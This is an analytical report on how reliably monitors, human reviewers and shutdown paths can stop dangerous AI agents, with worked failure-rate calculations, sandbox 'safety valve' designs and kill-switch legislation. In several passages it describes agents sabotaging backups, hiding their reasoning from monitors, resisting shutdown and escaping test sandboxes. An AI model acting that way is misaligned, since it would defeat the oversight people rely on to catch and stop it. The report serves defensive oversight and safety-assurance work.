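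In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people were divided on many of the items. But Kohli found much the same loss of independence when the models compared pairs of responses.

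The most relevant measurements come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards that check an agent's actions before they take effect. The test included 560 actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, which is close to the rate expected under independence. The rules' misses probably overlap less with a judge's because the rules match patterns in the text of an action rather than using a model.

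This result supports combining a learned monitor with fixed rules, even if the rules are too incomplete to serve as a possibly perfect channel. It may overstate the benefit, because developers had tuned or corrected the rules on most of the test actions. On a separate collection where every safeguard missed most cases, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang's tests also did not include attempts to get past both safeguards at once, which a determined attacker would make.

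Yang also shows that a safeguard's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but at least one AI judge already caught each of the newly caught cases. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions alone, yet it caught a few that combinations of three judges had missed.

Adding a monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors' false alarms never coincide, each can flag at most 0.05% of harmless transcripts for the company to stay within 10,000 alarms a year. That stricter limit will probably increase each monitor's miss rate.

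### The beta factor

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. If each of two similar channels fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers assign points for measures such as keeping the channels physically apart, using different technology in each and having different people maintain them. The resulting β is usually between 0.5% and 10%. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.7%, and the company would conclude that two monitors are enough.

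But for the two monitors in the earlier example, the formula gives the correct 1.7% only if β is about 0.31, and for Yang's two judges β must be about 0.46. The usual values are much lower because they describe equipment that mostly breaks down at random, where the main shared causes are factors such as heat, damp or a careless technician. A monitor that misses a dangerous transcript usually hasn't broken down, and whatever makes the transcript hard to judge affects the other monitor too.

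The checklist would also give credit for the wrong things, such as buying from two suppliers. That is a sensible precaution with pressure sensors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider. β also changes as monitors improve. If the monitors in the example stopped missing any easy transcripts, each would miss 4.1% instead of 5%, but they would still both miss 1.7%, so a larger share of their misses would coincide.

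The usual values remain reasonable for parts of the mechanism that fail like ordinary equipment, such as two servers in separate buildings. But if both monitors get their transcripts from the same logging program, a fault in that program disables both, so the company has to count the program as a single part.

### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

The judges in Yang's tests could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses, and the right count depends on what the person does next.

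A reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts cannot catch a dangerous one that the monitors missed, but can dismiss a correct flag, much as OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. The reviewers' misses therefore add to the monitors'. If the monitors together miss 0.5% of dangerous transcripts, the reviewers may dismiss only about another 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

Research on visual search suggests that spotting rare targets is very demanding. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with baggage images, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe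 trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible to it too.

People may miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

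Of the invented company's roughly 10,000 alarms a year, only ten would be real. If reviewers dismissed 30% of those, three dangerous episodes a year would go unstopped even with a perfect monitor. The true figure could be much lower, because reading a transcript for ten minutes is different from glancing at an image, and the monitor can highlight the suspicious step. But even the 7% that people missed when targets were common is seven times the company's limit for the whole mechanism.

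Obvious remedies for missed rare targets have mostly failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

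The company could put alarms raised by both monitors on a separate list, where real cases would be less rare. In the earlier example, this list would include about 92% of dangerous transcripts. If it included only 500 harmless ones, about one alarm in 55 would be real. The other 9,500 or so alarms would include a real case only about twice in three years, and reviewers would probably be even more likely to dismiss it. If they missed 30% of the real cases among these alarms, those misses alone would cause failures on 2% of demands. This is another reason for the trigger to stop the agent before anyone reviews the flag.

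### Planting false threats among the alarms

Airports deal with the same problem through threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the machine then reveals that it was artificial. This measures how often each screener misses a threat, gives them immediate feedback, and lets them see threats more often.

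The invented company can likewise mix transcripts of staged dangerous behaviour into the reviewers' alarms. Adding about 1,100 a year, or three a day, would raise the share of dangerous cases from 0.1% to 10% and take roughly 180 hours a year to review. That may still be too few to keep reviewers alert, because miss rates in the laboratory can exceed 40% even when 10% of cases are targets. Raising the share to 50% would double the reviewers' workload. A short weekly session in which half of the cases are dangerous and reviewers learn the answers straight away would take less time and be closer to the method that worked for Wolfe's group.

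The company can also use the planted cases to measure how often reviewers miss a case they should catch. If reviewers dismiss 55 of the 1,100, their miss rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of just over one percentage point. This rate applies only while reviewers regularly see planted cases. If the company stops planting them to save time, reviewers will rarely see a case they should catch, and their miss rate may rise without anyone noticing.

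Planted cases must not have telltale features, such as an unusual server name, or reviewers will learn to spot them. Reviewers may also come to recognise reused cases, as airport screeners can with the pictures in their software's library, so the company needs a steady supply of new ones. Someone other than the reviewers should choose them.

### Measuring the overlap

Testing two safeguards separately cannot show how often they fail together. If each monitor misses 5%, the joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 5%. To measure it, the company has to run both monitors on the same dangerous transcripts, count how many both miss, and compare that with the number expected if their misses were independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) makes this comparison for four ways of judging agent runs, although it counts joint flags instead of joint misses.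 A rule checker and a trained monitor flagged 131 of the same runs, close to the 136 expected by chance. The trained monitor and the test that had supplied its training labels flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with 93 expected by chance.

The number of shared cases depends on what the company wants to know. For two monitors that each miss 5%:

| Purpose | Shared dangerous cases needed |
| --- | --- |
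| Show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1% | 299, with no joint misses |
| Show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.25% | 1,197, with no joint misses |
| Distinguish the pair in the example from an independent pair | About 300 |
| Estimate a joint miss rate of 1.7% to within a fifth of its value | About 5,700 |

In 300 cases, a pair with independent misses would produce three or more joint misses 4% of the time, compared with 88% for the pair in the example. A few hundred cases are therefore enough to reveal a serious overlap but not to measure it precisely. Yang's figure of 1.3% for rules and a judge is based on seven joint misses, so the true rate could be from 0.5% to 2.6%. These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, not variations on a few tasks.

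With three or more safeguards, the company should count the cases that all of them miss, because the overlap between pairs does not determine this number. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models suggested that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, but all 67 actually failed on 5.2%. That was only 17 problems, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

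Reviewers should take part in the same test. The company can run the staged transcripts through the monitors and send the flagged ones to reviewers as ordinary alarms, so that the final count includes cases the monitors missed and cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed. Reviewing 300 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours, preferably spread over several months so that dangerous cases do not suddenly become common. Someone should then read every case that the monitors missed or the reviewers dismissed. If most involve the same kind of action, such as changes to retention periods, a simple rule for that action may help more than another general-purpose monitor.

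## Judging the whole case and renewing it after changes

The invented company now has test results for every part of its mechanism, and somebody has to decide whether they justify letting the agents run. An assurance case is the usual way to lay out the argument. It begins with the main claim, that the mechanism fails on at most 1 demand in 100. Beneath that come smaller claims about each step, with the evidence for each and the assumptions that connect the two. Suppose the company has this evidence:

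| Step | Evidence | Chance of failure | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 12 misses in 300 independent staged cases | 4% | Real dangerous agents are no harder to catch than staged ones |
| Responders order a stop | 22 failures to act in 1,100 planted alarms | 2% | Responders treat real alarms as they treat planted ones |
| The shutdown path stops the agent | Monthly partial tests and a full test every two years | 0.85% | Hidden failures arise about once in 50 years |

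All three steps have to work, so the mechanism stops a dangerous agent with a probability of 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.9915 = 0.933. It fails on 6.7% of demands, almost seven times the limit. At ten demands a year, it would fail to stop a dangerous agent about seven times in ten years.

This calculation assumes that all agent activity reaches the monitor. Suppose an engineer compares the monitor's logs with the bills for running the agents and finds that only 90% does. The probability of success falls to 0.9 × 0.933 = 0.84, so the mechanism fails on 16% of demands. The failure rate could be higher if dangerous transcripts are more common in the unmonitored activity. For example, if the unmonitored activity is on contractors' laptops that have fewer restrictions, and it accounts for 30% of dangerous transcripts, the mechanism fails on 35% of demands.

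### Finding the weakest link

An assessor can look for the weakest link by recalculating the result as if one step never failed:

| Step made perfect | Share of demands on which the mechanism fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% |
| Coverage | 6.7% |
| Monitor | 12.5% |
| Responders | 14.3% |
| Shutdown path | 15.3% |

Full coverage helps most and is probably also the easiest improvement to make, since it mostly involves connecting logs, whereas nobody knows how to build a monitor that misses nothing.

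Once coverage is complete, the monitor causes more failures than any other part. Even a perfect monitor would leave a failure rate of 2.8%, though, so the company needs several improvements. It can have the trigger stop the agent before anyone reviews the flag, which removes the responders' 2% failure rate. Suppose it also connects all but 0.1% of activity to the monitor, tests the whole shutdown path every six months, and finds a monitor that misses only 0.6% of dangerous transcripts. The mechanism then fails on 1 − 0.999 × 0.994 × 0.9975 = 0.95% of demands, barely within the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the new monitor misses no more than 0.6%, the company would have to test it on 498 independent staged cases without a miss.

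The assessor should also check whether each figure is a best estimate or an upper bound. Twelve misses in 300 cases give a best estimate of 4%, but at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as 6.4%. At that upper bound, the original mechanism with full coverage would fail on 9% of demands instead of 6.7%.

The company can send staged cases through the whole chain, from the log to the stopped agent, instead of multiplying separate figures for each step. If 299 independent cases all end in a stop, they support the 1% limit directly. Testing the steps separately takes more cases. If the company allowed the monitor to miss 0.4% and the responders 0.2%, it would need 748 monitor cases and 1,497 responder cases, all without a failure. But a test of the whole chain covers only the machines it runs on and the weeks it lasts, so the company still has to check its coverage and repeat its drills.

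### Doubt about the argument itself

The 0.95% is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat confidence in the argument as separate from the risk the argument describes. They compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong 1 time in 20.

To see how much confidence a real case would need, they took a small part of an argument that an AI model could not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%, while multiplying the seven confidences gives an overall confidence of 95.2%. If a developer were only 95% sure of each component, the overall confidence would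 be about 65% by addition or 70% by multiplication.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about the future, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components. For the invented company, one component is the assumption that real dangerous agents are no harder to catch than staged ones. So much can go wrong with stand-ins that it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of this.

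This doubt can matter more than the calculated failure rate. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the argument behind the calculated rate of 0.95%, and guesses that the mechanism would fail on half of all demands if the argument were wrong. The overall failure probability is then 0.95 × 0.0095 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.034, or 3.4%. Halving the calculated failure rate would lower this only to 3.0%, while halving the doubt would lower it to 2.2%. The company would therefore gain more from checking its assumptions than from repeating the same tests.

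The company may have many doubts to investigate. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how likely each is to prove justified, how much it would weaken the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also think confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. For example, the company could support its claimed miss rate with both staged cases and fresh incidents. However, a monitor that judges mainly by an agent's stated reasons could do well on both and still miss an agent that hides its real reasons.

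To estimate these probabilities, Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them after seeing the others' reasons. Other people could repeat the exercise and read the models' reasoning. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so close agreement among them would be weak evidence that they were right. Bringing in outsiders to find flaws in the developer's argument is more dependable.

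### Questions for an outside assessor

An outsider with limited time can learn a lot from a few direct questions. Each of the answers below should lead the assessor to refuse the company's claim:

| Question | Answer that should lead to refusal |
| --- | --- |
| What must the mechanism stop, how quickly and how reliably? | A description with no time limit or failure rate |
| Which agents can the monitor not see? | "None", without an independent list of agents to compare with the logs |
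| How many independent dangerous cases did you test? | The number of transcripts, regardless of how many came from the same task |
| Who wrote those cases? | The monitor's developers, or someone who showed them the cases beforehand |
| Why should the monitor catch a real dangerous agent too? | "It caught all the staged ones" |
| What happened to the cases it missed? | The company excluded them as unrealistic after seeing the result |
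| How often do two safeguards miss the same case? | A figure obtained by multiplying their separate miss rates |
| Who can stop an agent at three in the morning, and how long did it take in the last drill? | A name, but no drill |
| When did you last stop every agent, and what was still running ten minutes later? | Never, or nobody looked |
| Which version of each part did you test, and which is running today? | The versions differ, or nobody knows |
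| What result would make you stop using the agents? | No result would |

An assessor who refuses the claim could still accept a narrower one, so that the company doesn't have to switch off all the agents while it gathers better evidence. For example, the narrower claim could be that the agents are safe enough to run if they don't have permission to change backups.

The assessor also has to be free to refuse approval. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies they want to keep working with. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a group of experts advising the state recommended that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable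 Triggers*, from the compliance blog Bureau of AI, points out that a review is external but not independent if the reviewer sees only what the company selects. An assessor of the invented company should be able to add their own test cases and read the original results.

### Which changes void which evidence

A company may have good answers in January and no longer have them in March, because it has changed something in between. What it has to repeat depends on the change:

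| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that still holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New agent model | Miss rate, false alarm rate, estimate of ten demands a year, record from past use | Proofs about fixed rules, and drills of the stop command |
| New monitor, or new instructions or threshold for the old one | Miss rate, false alarm rate, overlap with other safeguards | Coverage, drills, and the staged cases if the developers have not seen them |
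| New tools | Hazard analysis, coverage, miss rate for damage done with the new tools, checks for what keeps running after a stop | Miss rate for damage done with the old tools, if agents use them as before |
| Longer tasks | Overall miss rate, checks for what keeps running after a stop | Miss rates for each length already tested, and fixed rules that judge one action at a time |

A new monitor is the easiest change to deal with. The company can run it on the existing staged cases in a few hours and measure its false alarm rate on a week of ordinary traffic.

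A new agent model makes renewal harder, even though the monitor stays the same. Rerunning the monitor on the old staged cases would give essentially the same result, because neither the monitor nor the transcripts have changed. That result measures how well the monitor catches the old model. The new model may justify its actions more persuasively or spread the damage over more steps. The company therefore needs dangerous transcripts from the new model, which take much longer to produce than to process.

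The record from past use also loses most of its value. If the company changes models every three months, each model faces only two or three demands. Even a perfect ten-year record would then be forty short records, each for a different model.

New tools can create dangers that the hazard analysis did not cover. If the company lets its agents manage cloud subscriptions, an agent could cancel the backup store's subscription, and the delete rule would not stop it. The shutdown drill would also need a new check, because a cancellation might go through after the agent has stopped.

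Longer tasks can raise the miss rate even if the monitor and the agent stay the same. In the earlier example of a monitor that does worse on long runs, the overall miss rate rises from 1.85% to 3.2% if long runs go from 30% to 60% of dangerous runs. The company can calculate this from its existing results if it has already tested runs of the new length.

Repeating every test before every update would be slow, so the company could release a new model in stages. If the monitor catches all 59 of the first new test cases, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. That might be enough to let the new model work on servers without backups while the testers prepare the remaining 240 cases. The company should decide in advance which changes require new tests, because a team with a deadline will be tempted to describe its update as minor. The assurance case should also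 have an expiry date, because people start using agents for new kinds of work without reporting the change.

### The hope that a trigger activates on weaker systems first

Anyone who relies on testing each new model assumes that the model is not already too dangerous to test. This is a concern because almost any goal can give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off. By the time anyone notices that a system is dangerously capable, it may be able to prevent its own shutdown.

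*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines the unusual idea of making shutdown the system's main goal. The system does useful work as a secondary goal because it cannot reach the off switch. If it becomes capable enough to reach the switch, it turns itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

The system runs inside two sandboxes, which are software enclosures that restrict what it can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch lies between them. Any ability that would worry the developers should be enough to escape the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If the system ever gained unrestricted internet access, it would visit that page before doing anything else. To detect an ability to manipulate people,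 they could set puzzles about what other people think, since solving these should be easier than manipulating someone.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous system this way if four assumptions held:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers try a system between those two levels, and finish evaluating it, before they try anything more powerful.
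- That system escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building more powerful systems.

The second assumption rules out large jumps in ability. Suppose a single score could measure ability, with escape possible above 60 and danger beginning at 80. Developers who build systems that score 50, 65 and 85 get a warning from the one that scores 65. If they go straight from 50 to 85, their first system capable of escaping is already dangerous. It might still press the switch, but nobody would have seen a weaker system do so first.

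Abilities also develop unevenly. A new model could be far better at hacking than the last one but no better at persuasion, so the inner sandbox needs a way out for every dangerous ability, including any that the developers have not thought of. A company that buys its models also cannot control how much more capable the supplier's next version will be, and better tools can suddenly make the same model more capable.

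The assumption about stopping looks doubtful because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after the alert of 5 July 2026. Conitzer worries that developers would slightly strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown, which would defeat its purpose.

Developers could partly test the valve by giving today's models easy access to the switch and checking whether they press it immediately. Conitzer notes that a language model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its stated goal, so a model trained to finish every task might complete its work before pressing the switch. A valve that never opens would be hard to interpret, because the system may be too weak to reach the switch or may not be pursuing it. Conitzer presents the valve as one possible tool among others and warns against false confidence. The invented company could not count it towards the 1% target, because no one has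 measured how often such a valve fails.

### Forbidding, containing or monitoring

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that no test is acceptable for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods to obtain as much reward as possible. Such an agent could get more reward by taking control away from people. A test that gives it a real opportunity to do so is dangerous. Without that opportunity, the agent may realise that it is being tested and behave well, so testers learn little. The researchers would therefore forbid developers to build such agents and would control the resources needed to build them.

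The substitutes for a direct test (drills, staged cases and back-tests) do not overcome this argument, because they all rely on agents that the company can safely observe or on records of agents that did limited damage. It is hard to decide which systems the ban should cover, because regulators would have to recognise a sufficiently capable agent before anyone tests it. The argument does not apply to every agent that can delete a backup. Current models are good at recognising tests when asked, but there is much less evidence that they use this ability to hide dangerous plans. As long as they mostly do not hide such plans, tests can still find real faults, as they did with the monitor that missed Claude Mythos 5.

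Engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make the surrounding system safe, so that less depends on the AI. The invented company could keep its backups in storage that no person or agent can erase for 30 days. An attempt to delete the backups would then no longer be a demand on the monitor, because the storage would block it.

Removing demands also makes the target for the remaining ones easier to meet. Suppose these restrictions remove nine of the ten demands a year. The mechanism then faces about ten demands in ten years and is allowed to fail on one, so the permitted failure probability rises from 1% to 10%. The original mechanism, with its 6.7% failure rate, would pass without any improvement to the monitor, as long as its coverage was complete. Adding the restrictions is probably the best use of the company's next month of work. However, agents need some access to be useful,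 and the remaining demands may be the hardest to recognise. Agents might also get around the restrictions, which are software, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment meant to contain them.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use restrictions too, but they rely heavily on several layers of monitoring. They can reasonably point out that fixed restrictions often cannot distinguish sabotage from housekeeping. Even a mechanism that fails on 6.7% of demands stops more than nine in ten dangerous episodes, which is a strong reason to install one. It is a much weaker reason to run agents that the company would otherwise consider too dangerous, because that decision depends on the episodes the mechanism does not stop.

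### What the law requires

A company can comply with the existing rules on stopping AI systems without calculating a failure probability. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behavior, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The article sets no failure rate and no schedule for testing the button. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. An agent that tidies up a company's servers would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

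Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Their operators would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents, including when an AI system sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour.

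Some of these conditions are met only after harm has happened, and an official can act on hidden behaviour only if a monitor or person has discovered it. Anadolu Agency also describes audits and inspections to confirm that a company has carried out an order. At Salem, such an inspection would have found the stuck breakers only after they had failed, but a good proof test could have found them beforehand.

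Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that companies might do just enough to satisfy the government and then stop. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls the result "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a serious objection to a law that requires only that a switch exist, but it would be weaker against one that required regular drills with published results, because a company could fail a drill. The bill includes fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who favours strict rules, doubts that Congress has the votes to override a presidential veto of such measures.

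California has come closer to requiring evidence that a switch works. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order does not require companies to install one, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required certain developers to be able to shut their models down. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the experts were to consider having independent organisations verify on an ongoing basis that the shutoff works. The order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria these organisations must meet.

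The resulting report came out in November. Hadfield, one of the five researchers who had argued in *Science* that some agents are too dangerous to test, was one of its four expert advisers. The report recommends that developers prepare procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, independent bodies would test these procedures periodically to check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to stop.

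Under the proposal, a shutdown order would take effect at once, although a company could challenge it in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding and that the state has no such power today. In early December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), any special session to pass the bills would probably be left to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put independent verification and shutdown authority into law.
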